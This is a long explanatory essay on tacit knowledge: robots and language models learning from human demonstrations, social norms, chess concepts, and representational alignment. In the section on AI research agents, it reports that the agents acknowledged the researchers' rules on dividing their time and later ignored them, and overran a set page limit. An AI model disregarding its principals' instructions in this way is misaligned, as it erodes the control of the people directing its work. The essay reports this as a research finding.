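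Recordings from other bodies can help even without such careful conversion. Nelson and colleagues describe an earlier project that pooled over a million recordings from many kinds of robot. A model trained on the pool did about 50% better than its predecessor on "emergent" tasks, which required skills that were missing from its own robot's recordings.

Ordinary video is the most plentiful record of human skill, but it gives a robot the least information about how to move its own body. *SurgVIL* (2026) is an attempt to use openly available surgical videos to train surgical robots. A video of an operation shows the order of the steps, where the instruments go, and how the tissue stretches, but not how hard the surgeon is pulling. A robot can sometimes estimate the force from how far the tissue moves, but stiff tissue under a strong pull may look much like soft tissue under a weak one.

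MT3 had this problem with backpacks. To put a book into one, the robot had to lift the flap with the book, and how the flap moved depended on its stiffness. A movement that worked on one backpack often failed on another that looked similar. Dreczkowski and colleagues point out that a robot can't determine such properties in advance from vision alone. Touch would reveal them as soon as the book met the flap, but MT3 could not have used this information because it doesn't adjust a movement once it has begun. A behaviour-cloning policy that keeps processing camera images could adapt to some extent as the flap moved.

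So touch probably matters most when the right action depends on how much a material resists and that resistance is hard to see in time. Clipping a pig's bile duct may not be such a case, since the SRT-H robot succeeded at it after training on recordings that contained images and instrument positions but no force measurements. Colonoscopy seems a better candidate, because the surgeon has to feel how hard the bowel resists. Researchers could measure what touch adds by training the same robot twice on the same demonstrations, once with force readings and once without.

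### What a success rate leaves open

New Atlas quoted Axel Krieger, one of the developers of SRT-H, as saying that the work was a step towards "robots that truly understand surgical procedures". The eight successful operations can't show this, because MT3 succeeded at hundreds of household tasks by replaying recordings, and few people would say that it understands those tasks.

A success rate shows that a machine has acquired a skill under the conditions of the test. Kim and colleagues' robot would have scored the same whether it recognised the duct by what it connects or by a pattern of brightness that happens to mark ducts under this endoscope's light. To tell which it used, researchers have to change the conditions so that the two lead to different actions. Kim and colleagues made one such change when they added red dye to imitate blood. The robot had never seen tissue that looked like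 this but still performed well, so it probably did not depend on the usual colours alone.

The instructions refer to the "left tube" and the "right tube", and the robot always starts with the left one, which is typically the duct. Another test would be to give the robot an organ with the artery on the left. It would start with the artery if it had learned to tell left from right, and with the duct if it had learned to tell ducts from arteries. Starting with the wrong tube might do no harm, because the robot clips and cuts both in the end.

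## Social and professional knowledge learned from human records

Whether a joke suits a funeral depends on what the mourners think of it, while a robot's clip closes a duct or fails to regardless of what anyone thinks. Nobody has written down all the rules for which jokes are suitable. Collins called this kind of knowledge collective and held that people draw on it by living in a society. Large language models are a good test of that claim because they learn mainly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of human writing and have never lived in a society.

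### What Collins thinks now

Predictions about what machines can't do have often been wrong. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, recalls that Hubert Dreyfus and Collins both argued that computers would never drive, but driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities. Collins has become more cautious, and in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) accept that AI keeps doing things its critics had declared impossible and that future developments could overturn their own arguments.

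They think neural networks come much closer than earlier programs to taking part in human society, but that two things are still missing. Language models learn from writing, while experts form many of their judgements by talking in small groups, long before anybody writes anything down. People also learn in a certain order, with general training before specialist training. Collins (2024) had already argued in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* that learning from the internet is not the same as growing up among people.

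Collins once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. It looked professional and was by a physics professor, but they all chose to ignore it. They had never heard of the journal or the author, the journal's authors seemed to cite mostly one another, and the paper resembled other cranky attacks on relativity. Collins and Thorne say that physicists learn to make such judgements mainly through talk, and that the judgements are almost entirely tacit.

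However, the physicists supplied seven of the eight reasons on Collins's list when he asked them, so much of this knowledge could be put into words, although it had not been. A machine could also check some of the reasons, such as the author's record. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might reach similar criteria from written sources, but they object that relying on such statistics would rule out every radical new idea. One physicist said he knew he might be missing an unknown Einstein.

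Collins and Thorne also accept that models that can handle speech could learn more of this knowledge. They imagine placing one among the physicists, where Collins himself spent 45 years, though they think it would be dangerous to let models learn from uncontrolled conversations. Collins's present claim is therefore mostly about what language models have been exposed to, and leaves open what a machine could learn from better exposure.

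Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, which concerns the internal structure that explains what a system does. Budding and Collins could both be right, because they define tacit knowledge differently.

### Goats after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne predict that language models will fail on questions so new that nobody has written about them. They tested this in April 2025 with a variation on the Monty Hall problem. In the usual version, one box contains a car and two contain goats. A contestant picks box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat and offers her box B instead. Switching raises her chance of winning the car from 1/3 to 2/3. In the new version, the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse.

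All ten people whose answers counted considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, but none of the 20 language models did, and all of them advised switching. Someone who wants a goat has a 2/3 chance of getting one from box A and a 1/3 chance from box B. One person sensibly asked for box C, where the goat was already visible.

The test was small, and Collins and Thorne set aside four of the 14 human replies, but these limits can hardly explain a difference of ten to nil. A more serious problem is that they had just explained the original puzzle and its solution to the human participants, which made the apocalypse stand out as the new part. The models got the question without this explanation and could have taken the apocalypse for an irrelevant detail. It would have been fairer to give the models the same explanation first.

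Collins and Thorne also use the puzzle to explain why models improve. In 2023, Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass, and it still advised switching. It later answered correctly, presumably because people had discussed Fraser's example online or because its developers had corrected it. But ChatGPT also gave a perfect answer to a new version Collins invented, in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes. Collins and Thorne find this success puzzling, and it does seem hard to explain by earlier discussion. They expect models to solve the apocalypse version once their paper has circulated, so a later success wouldn't count against their explanation. To find out whether models have improved at reasoning, someone would have to keep a supply of new puzzles unpublished.

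### Singing on a bus

Most social knowledge is already familiar to everyone. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) asked four language models to estimate the average human rating of 555 scenarios. Each scenario paired one of 37 behaviours, such as singing, flirting or belching, with one of 15 situations, such as a bus, a church or a job interview. The ratings came from 555 Americans, who each judged 50 scenarios on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

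GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the averages. The researchers also compared how far each model and each person was, on average, from the group's rating. They repeated the comparison with the models' estimates rounded, because people could give only whole numbers.

| Model | Average error, in points | People it beat | People it beat with rounded estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
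| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

These percentages make the models look better than they are, because the models predicted average ratings while each person gave their own opinion. Someone may know that most people dislike singing on a bus and still rate it 8 themselves. The study's standard errors imply that ratings of a typical scenario spread by about 2 points around their average. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a person who knew every average exactly but reported their own views would still be off by about 1.6 points. GPT-4.5's error of 0.68 is roughly the error from averaging the ratings of six randomly chosen people. That is impressive, but it doesn't show that GPT-4.5 knows the norms better than every person in the study.

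Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate a behaviour are largely reporting what they think the shared norm is. They suggest improving the comparison by asking people to predict the average too.

The models tended to misjudge scenarios in the same direction, with correlations between their errors ranging from 0.29 to 0.60. On average, people rated the appropriateness of mumbling at the movies at 4.0 and kissing there at 4.6, while every model rated mumbling below 2 and kissing above 6. Three of the four models also rated reading in church as much less appropriate than people did. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people took reading in church to mean reading hymns and prayers, that mumbling is a considerate way to talk during a film, and that stories contain more kissing in cinemas than real audiences would welcome.

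The researchers admit that these explanations are speculative. If the explanations are right, the models may lack experience that text can't fully replace. But models that learn from similar text could share mistakes for that reason alone, and the models tested a few months later didn't make some of the mistakes. GPT-4.5's largest error was to rate waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.0, when people gave it 7.7. The three models tested later all came within about a point of the human rating.

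### From rating to behaving

A phrase like "sing on a bus" already identifies the action and the setting. A passenger on a real bus has to notice for himself that the others are on their way home from a football match, or that the woman opposite is crying. Knowing that it is fine to talk at a family dinner also doesn't tell a guest what to say. If his first remark offends someone, he needs to repair the damage, much as a car that has drifted onto the verge needs to return to the road.

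An average rating can also match no one's actual view. Suppose half of the people in a country would rate praying aloud before dinner 9 and the other half would rate it 0. A perfect prediction of the average would be 4.5, but a dinner guest needs to know which half his hosts belong to.

A guest who could predict every rating might still behave badly if he didn't care about the ratings. The study tested only prediction, but it is good evidence that human writing contains a great deal of etiquette that nobody has set out as rules.

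### Passing as someone who sees colour

Experiments with people can show how much a learner gets from language without the experience behind it. Collins (2004) argued in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* that a community's language depends on the bodies of its members, but that an individual can learn it without such a body. He called the result interactional expertise, meaning fluency in a group's talk without the ability to do what the group does.

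Collins, Robert Evans and two colleagues tested this in *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006) with a version of Alan Turing's imitation game. A judge with normal colour vision sends written questions to two hidden people and has to work out which one is colour-blind. One also has normal colour vision and answers honestly, while the other is colour-blind and pretends not to be. In the comparison game, the judge is colour-blind, and a person with normal colour vision pretends to be colour-blind.

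Judges generally couldn't identify colour-blind people who pretended to have normal colour vision, but they did much better at spotting people with normal vision who pretended to be colour-blind. Collins and colleagues say this is because colour-blind people have heard others talk about colour all their lives, while most people with normal vision have heard very little from colour-blind people about their lives. If passing took only a talent for pretending, both groups should have managed it.

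Most colour-blind people see some colours, so people blind from birth are a harder test of whether someone can learn about colour without seeing it. An article from the British Psychological Society describes a study that compared 20 people blind from birth with 19 sighted people. In one experiment, participants named common colours for 54 kinds of object, from strawberries to stop signs, and said whether two objects of the same kind would probably be the same colour. The researchers concluded that blind people develop a rich understanding of colour through language alone.

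These results make it more plausible that a language model could learn about experiences it has never had. But every participant had a human brain and had learned to talk by talking with people who answered and corrected them. A model trained on a fixed record of the same words may learn less. The game also tests only what people say, so a colour-blind man who passes may still buy unripe tomatoes. The idea remains disputed. Ribeiro and Lima have criticised it, and Collins and Evans (2016) defend it in *A thousand words is worth a picture*.

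### Copying the best support agents

Some jobs consist mostly of conversation. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a company that sells business software. Some got an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that suggested replies they could use, edit or ignore. Its developers had trained it on past chats labelled by outcome, giving extra weight to chats by the best agents.

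With the assistant, agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average, up from about 2.0 to 2.3. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained 30%. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The best agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

This pattern would make sense if the assistant had learned the best agents' habits and passed them on to novices. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report two other findings that fit this explanation. When the software failed, agents still did better than before they had the assistant, especially those who had followed its suggestions closely. The chats of less skilled agents also came to resemble those of skilled ones, though the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

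How managers selected agents probably doesn't explain most of the gain. Managers decided who got the assistant and when, and the agents they chose were already solving more problems than those who never got it. But the researchers compared agents with their own earlier performance and allowed for growing experience. They also found similar effects in a pilot that assigned the assistant at random to about half of some 50 workers, although they had no data on the pilot's control group and had to use all the other agents for comparison.

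Saved time is a more plausible alternative explanation for novices' larger gains. The assistant also provided links to technical documents, and a novice who types slowly and doesn't know the manuals would gain more from ready-made replies and links than an expert would, even if the replies contained nothing learned from the best agents. The average improvement was mostly in speed. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, while customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved hardly changed. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, nearly half of the workers surveyed strongly agreed that the suggestions made them faster, but only 28% strongly agreed that the suggestions were good. Saved typing can't explain why agents still did better when the software failed, but they might have remembered what was in the manuals rather than their best colleagues'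 habits.

The growing resemblance between chats is also ambiguous, because the assistant improved agents' written English, particularly outside the United States. That alone could make a weaker agent sound more like a stronger one. A company could test whether the best agents' habits mattered by training one assistant on their chats and another on the same number of chats by average agents, then comparing the gains.

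Some of those habits were not very tacit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention that top agents ask more questions before they offer a solution, which a manager could tell a novice in one sentence. Others, such as calming an angry customer, are harder to describe. The study doesn't show whether the assistant could have done the job alone, because agents could reject bad suggestions and the assistant made no suggestions on topics where it had too few examples.

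### Judging research

A support chat records nearly everything that agent and customer say to each other, but a scientific paper leaves out most of the dead ends and the conversations in which somebody decided to abandon them. If researchers learn judgement mainly through such conversations, as Collins thinks, machines that learned from published papers should be weak at it.

For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each question to an AI agent, a language model that can run programs and use the web by itself. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as conference submissions.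 They scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Unlike most of the novices in the laboratory trial described earlier, they completed their practical work, but they failed at deciding what was worth doing. Their first ideas resembled the authors' own early ones, but the agents abandoned these after small tests with artificial or hand-picked data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

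Automated reviewers had already given the agents many of the objections that the human experts later raised, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But the agents gave serious and minor objections similar weight, and mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They were rather like Ryle's chess player, who could recite every maxim but couldn't tell which one applied to the position.

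One would expect this if knowing which objection is fatal is tacit, but other explanations also fit. The agents lost track of instructions as the days went on, and the task required them to produce a paper even if none of their ideas worked. Models may also have had much more practice at short tasks with checkable answers. An agent could have good judgement about a single experiment and still fail for any of these reasons.

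Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. The researchers repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. This agent found better data but otherwise failed in much the same way, and it spent its whole budget in just over two days. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

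### Automation and explicit knowledge

Economists are interested in tacit knowledge because it affects which jobs machines can take over. The labour economist David Autor argued in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014) that tasks requiring flexibility, judgement and common sense remained very hard to automate, because people do them by following rules they can't state. Brynjolfsson and Li (2024), in *The Economics of Generative AI*, describe the expert systems of the 1980s, which consisted of hundreds or thousands of if-then rules that programmers drew from interviews with experts. These systems had limited commercial success. One possible reason is that experts leave things out when they describe their work, as the surgeons did when they omitted half the steps of a colonoscopy.

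Autor noted that computer scientists were trying to get around the problem with machines that learn from human examples. The customer-support assistant is a partial success for that approach. It suggests that a task may be possible to automate even if nobody can describe it, at least where people leave full records of doing it and someone can tell which attempts went well. Support work meets both conditions, whereas research has a patchy record and takes an expert to judge.

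In Communications of the ACM in 2021, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati complained that enthusiasm for learning from examples had gone too far. He agreed that machines have to learn to recognise faces this way, because people can't explain how they recognise them. But he objected that researchers had also trained a system on billions of examples to solve Rubik's Cube, whose rules are simple, and that companies were turning their written procedures into data so that machines could relearn the procedures from it. He compared this to a new employee who refuses to be told how the company works and insists on learning by watching.

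Kambhampati thought this made systems less safe as well as less efficient. He cited a commercial skin cancer detector that could misjudge harmless moles when surgeons had marked the skin beside them with ink. This is the same kind of mistake as braking because the brake light is on. A doctor could have told the developers that ink doesn't matter, but only if it had occurred to her that a machine might use it as evidence.

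Language models now accept instructions in ordinary words, which answers part of his complaint, but they don't always follow those instructions. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents how to divide their time, and the agents acknowledged the rules but later ignored them. The researchers also set a limit of nine pages, and both papers ran onto a tenth. A few lines of conventional code could have enforced that limit without any learning.

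## Whether trained systems come to share human concepts

Researchers can try to learn how a surgical robot recognises a bile duct by examining its network's internal activity, since its success rate doesn't show this. Chess is well suited to this kind of study because people have spent centuries naming its concepts, programs can measure how good a move is, and some of the strongest players are machines that were trained without human games.

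### What chess masters see

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed positions from real games for five seconds to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. The master put about 16 of the roughly 25 pieces in the right place at the first attempt, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the others, so he didn't simply have a better memory.

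Chase and Simon also had the players copy a position that stayed in view. The pieces a player placed after a single glance tended to be close together, share a colour, or attack or defend one another. They concluded that a master perceives familiar groups, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remembers a handful of groups instead of two dozen pieces. However, they tested only one master. In 1996, Fernand Gobet and Simon found that masters keep a small advantage in recall even on random boards, perhaps because a few familiar groups turn up by chance.

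These groups explain how masters remember positions, and probably help them find good moves quickly. But a player who saw the board differently might still play well.

### Reading concepts out of AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Its network takes a position and gives a probability for each move and a forecast of the result. A search routine uses both to look ahead. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) looked for human concepts in this network.

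McGrath and colleagues used probes, which are simple formulas that predict from a network's internal activity whether a concept applies. AlphaZero's network represents a chess position as 16,384 numbers after each of its 20 layers. A probe for check, for example, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is high enough, the prediction is that the king is in check. The researchers chose the weights using up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested the probes on 30,000 others, without changing the network.

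The board already contains all the information needed to tell whether the king is in check. In a longer version of the paper (2021), the researchers compare this to an encrypted photograph, which contains the same information as the original but is much harder to use. A probe tests whether the network has put the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. For comparison, McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the raw board, on an untrained network, and on random labels.

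Some of the concepts, including king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move), came from the formula that Stockfish, a conventional chess program, uses to evaluate positions. The researchers defined 116 more, such as whether a pawn is pinned to its king. Many of these concepts could be read from AlphaZero's network with high but imperfect accuracy, often after about 32,000 of its million training steps. The values it gave the pieces also settled near those beginners learn, such as nine pawns for a queen.

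A machine can learn to play chess better than any person without human examples, and many human concepts still arise in it. This is plausibly because those concepts reflect how the game works as well as how people think about it. For example, a player who keeps giving away queens will lose, regardless of how it learned to play.

It is less clear how much of the network as a whole corresponds to human concepts. McGrath and colleagues looked for concepts people had already defined, and most of the patterns an automatic method picked out in the later layers remain unexplained. Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to decode from AlphaZero's network as the system improved, then harder as it became stronger still.

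Separate training runs also led to different ways of playing. In one well-known opening, many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. Of four networks that McGrath and colleagues trained, two gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the other reply a probability nearly as high.

### Predicting people

McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, adapted AlphaZero's design to predict the moves people would make, including their mistakes. They trained nine versions of their program, Maia, each on 12 million games from the website Lichess between players of similar rating, a measure of playing strength. They compared Maia with Stockfish and with Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

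| Program | How it chooses a move | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Searches ahead, using rules written by experts | 33–41% |
| Leela | Learned from games against itself | up to 46% |
| Maia | Learned to predict human players | up to 52.9% |

A typical position offers more than 30 legal moves, so Leela's 46% is high for a program that had learned nothing from people. Much of how people play evidently follows from trying to win. But playing well and predicting people are separate tasks. Limiting how far Stockfish looked ahead weakened it but didn't make it play like a weak person, and its strongest version usually predicted even low-rated players better than its weaker versions did. Looking ahead makes AlphaZero much stronger, but it cut Maia's match with human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points.

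The same network design can be used both to predict human chess moves and to play strong chess. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained one design on human games to make Maia-3, which matched 57.1% of human moves on a test where the original Maia matched 51.6%. When trained on games that an engine played against itself, the design raised Leela's rating by over 100 points.

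Maia doesn't copy every human habit. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), it favours captures and checks, as people do, but is no more reluctant than Leela to move pieces backwards. People may be reluctant because they sit at one side of the board, which Maia doesn't do.

*Matilda* (2026) recounts that adjusting Maia to predict one player's moves required at least 5,000 of that player's games, and that 1,000 were too few. A later method that starts from the profiles of other players needs only about 20. This supports a weak form of the third claim, about learning from few demonstrations, because knowing how people generally play greatly reduced the number of games needed. But the system got this knowledge from additional human games, and nobody had to give it a list of human concepts.

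### Concepts that go unused

McGrath and colleagues warn that probes show correlation, not causation. A network may compute a concept as an intermediate step and then discard it, or the concept may only correlate with a feature that the network does use. Probes could read Stockfish's measure of imbalance, which compares the two sides' combinations of pieces, from AlphaZero's early layers but not from its final layer, and the measure contributed almost nothing to AlphaZero's evaluation of positions.

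*Maia-2* (Tang and colleagues, 2024) provides a clearer case. It replaces Maia's separate networks with one that takes the players' ratings as an input, so a researcher can change only the rating. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a serious mistake for weak players and the best move for strong ones. They trained probes for 172 concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. The probes were right about 96% of the time on average, and their accuracy hardly varied with the rating. When Maia-2 predicts that a weak player will overlook a threat to her queen, a probe can usually still detect the threat in the network's activity.

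Jiao and colleagues then tested whether better moves could be recovered from that activity. They retrained only the last layer, which turns the activity into a choice of move, using positions that involved a given concept. On new positions, the share of best moves at the lowest ratings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Most of the improvement remained when the researchers trained the layer only on activity from the highest rating and then used it at lower ones, which suggests that the gain did not come mainly from the layer learning new chess. They also amplified internal features linked to the relevant concepts, without retraining Maia-2. This raised the share to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified random features.

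Similarly, a father playing chess with his daughter may see that his queen is under attack and leave it there so that she can win. The concept is available to him, but it doesn't lead him to save the queen. By the criterion given at the beginning, a concept is a machine's own only if the machine uses it, and a successful probe doesn't show that it does.

These studies also don't show whether Maia or AlphaZero is more human-like inside, because the two teams used different lists of concepts and scored their probes differently.

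### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero may also have concepts that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for some without starting from human labels. In each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected. Each candidate concept was a set of weights, like a probe's, that scored the chosen line at least as high as the rejected ones at every step.

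The researchers kept a candidate concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from AlphaZero's games didn't consistently describe those concepts better than patterns from human games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, attempted puzzles based on the surviving concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them. Together, they chose AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards.

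In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further up the board, so that Black would chase it away with a pawn, and then moved it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king, which made White's later queen sacrifice work. Without the advance, the sacrifice would have lost the game.

All four players improved, but the sample was tiny and the study had no comparison group that practised on unrelated AlphaZero puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general. They also find it hard to say exactly what the puzzles for a given concept have in common.

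If the result holds up, it shows the grandmasters learning from a teacher whose concepts seem to have differed from theirs from the start, which the studies of laser builders and bow makers could not show. They learned each concept from about four examples, but they were already among the best players in the world, so they had plenty of shared knowledge to build on.

### Comparing similarity tables

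Representational similarity analysis compares which objects two systems treat as alike. Unlike probing, it doesn't require the researcher to choose a concept to look for. Sucholutsky and Griffiths describe the basic procedure in *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?* A researcher shows both systems the same objects, makes a table for each system showing how similarly it treats each pair, and compares the tables.

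Suppose the objects are a lemon, an orange and a tennis ball, and similarity runs from 0 to 1.

| | Lemon and orange | Lemon and tennis ball | Orange and tennis ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Model | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The person groups the two fruits, while the model groups the two yellow things. To compare the rows, we subtract each row's average (0.4 for the person and 0.5 for the model), which leaves +0.5, −0.2 and −0.3 for the person, and +0.1, +0.2 and −0.3 for the model. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 0.10. Dividing by √(0.38 × 0.14) to account for each row's spread gives a correlation of about 0.43.

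If a hammer replaces the tennis ball, the person and the model both rate each fruit's similarity to the hammer at 0.1. The correlation rises to exactly 1, although the model still judges similarity by colour. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence of shared concepts unless the test includes objects that people would group differently from a model using another criterion.

Researchers can measure how similarly a model represents two objects by comparing its internal activity for each. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* does this for an odd-one-out game, in which people see three objects and pick the one least like the others. For each pair of objects, the study multiplies the network's activity values for one object by the corresponding values for the other and adds up the products. The pair with the highest total counts as the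 most similar, and the remaining object is the odd one out. In the example above, the person would pick the tennis ball and the model would pick the orange.

### Object concepts in language models

Researchers can also ask a language model to compare objects directly. For *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025), Changde Du and colleagues collected about 4.7 million odd-one-out choices among 1,854 everyday objects from a language model and a model that also takes in pictures. Sixty-six dimensions accounted well for the choices, and many were easy to interpret, such as whether something is an animal or food. The resulting similarities between objects also partly matched activity in human brain regions that respond to objects and scenes. Du and colleagues concluded that the models' concepts are similar to human ones but not identical.

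Other studies also found that models resemble people, within limits. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 4,442 words. The models were close to people on matters such as emotion, but less close on what things feel like or how people move to use them. According to *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment*, similarity ratings from GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed closely with people's, but the models had trouble reproducing differences between individuals.

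A model's answers may only show that it can predict what people would say, as the anthropologist could about unclean foods. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) is better evidence of shared concepts, because it examined the representations that language models formed while inferring concepts. Those representations predicted people's judgements and resembled patterns of brain activity. But the models had learned from human writing, and their success doesn't show that a model with different concepts would have done worse.

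### Do large models converge?

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as models improve, their representations become more alike, even when one model learns from text and another from images. They suggested that the models are approaching the same statistical representation of the world. If they are right, and if human concepts also reflect that world, capable machines might come to share many of our concepts without anyone designing them to.

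Huh and colleagues measured the similarity of two models as the share of an item's nearest neighbours in one that are also its nearest neighbours in the other. The score between text and picture models rose with ability but reached only about 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but acknowledges that nobody agrees on what the models are converging towards.

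Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, objected that some of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 6-layer models give 36 comparisons, and two 24-layer models give 576. If scores for unrelated layers scatter independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 36 will average about 0.11 and the best of 576 about 0.15. The larger models will then seem more alike even if they have nothing in common.

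To correct for this, one can shuffle the objects in one model's table many times and check how far the real score exceeds the shuffled ones. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that this correction largely removed the trend in measures of overall similarity, but not the trend in nearest neighbours. Larger models may be increasingly consistent in placing an orange among the things most like a lemon, but not in how similar they make the two.

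Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting the best score across all layers can itself make the overall trend disappear, so they consider the question open. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that similar representations would not prove that a single underlying reality produced them.

Models might also converge simply because they all learn from text and photographs that reflect what people find worth recording. AlphaZero helps test this explanation because it learned chess without human games. McGrath and colleagues found that human concepts developed in a remarkably similar way when they trained it a second time, which suggests that a task alone can push networks towards similar representations. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and there may be much less to push a network towards a human concept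 such as tactlessness.

### Good results from disordered networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues questioned whether good results are a sign of well-organised representations. They studied small networks that each draw one picture, such as a skull, by giving a colour for every point. Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose which pictures to "breed" from. The researchers trained other networks in the conventional way to draw the same pictures.

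The networks drew almost identical pictures but had different internal structures. Changing a single weight in a bred network could open the skull's mouth or close one of its eyes. Similar changes in a conventionally trained network tended to distort several parts of the skull at once. Networks that draw a single picture are very different from large language models, and nobody knows how far the result applies to them. But the result does show that a network can produce a correct output from an internal structure that a person would find badly jumbled. This counts against the first claim, about matching the demonstrator in familiar situations, although we can infer little from it about new situations.

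### Why correlation is not enough

To find out whether human-like representations affect how well a model imitates people, researchers have to change the representations and keep the rest of the system as similar as possible. If they only compared existing models and found that those with more human-like representations imitated people better, the representations might be helping, or better training might have improved both. Even if every successful model had human-like representations, that would not show that such representations are necessary. The models might all have learned from similar human data, and a machine trained differently might succeed with other concepts.

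The relationship between human-likeness and performance can also be U-shaped. Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models on learning from a single example. The models whose measures of similarity matched people's most closely did well, as did those that matched least, while models in between did worse. The theory behind this result treats each label as a hint about which things are alike. A hint that is reliably wrong can be as useful as one that is reliably right, because the learner can reverse it.

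Sucholutsky and Griffiths still regard human-like representations as a prerequisite for learning human values. But their result suggests that such representations are only one way to learn well from few examples. Their models learned to label pictures, which is much simpler than copying a surgeon or a dinner guest.

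## Experiments that make machine representations more human-like

Researchers began by comparing finished models because that is easier than changing a model's representation. One comparison suggested that becoming slightly more human-like could be worse for a model than not becoming human-like at all.

### Where the U-shape came from

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, predicted the U-shaped relationship before they tested it on 491 vision models. They imagined a teacher who describes a new object to a student by comparing it with objects they both know. For example, she tells him that a tangerine is more like a lemon than like a tennis ball. If he groups things differently, some of her answers are false by his standards. Let ε be the share of false answers. Each answer then gives him only

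*C* = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information instead of a full bit, so he needs at least 1/*C* times as many answers.

| Answers that are false for the student | Answers he needs in place of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
| 10% | about 190 |
| 30% | about 840 |
| 50% | no number is enough |
| 90% | about 190 |

The last row assumes that the student knows he should reverse the answers.

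To test the prediction, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared the models' measures of similarity with over 425,000 judgements from 1,200 people. They also tested how well the models learned from few examples and recognised unusual pictures of familiar things. The figures below are average accuracies for groups of five models.

| Pictures | Most human-like | Nearest the average | Least human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
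| Photographs that usually fool models | 60% | 10% | 31% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 62% | 39% | 51% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48% | 27% | 38% |

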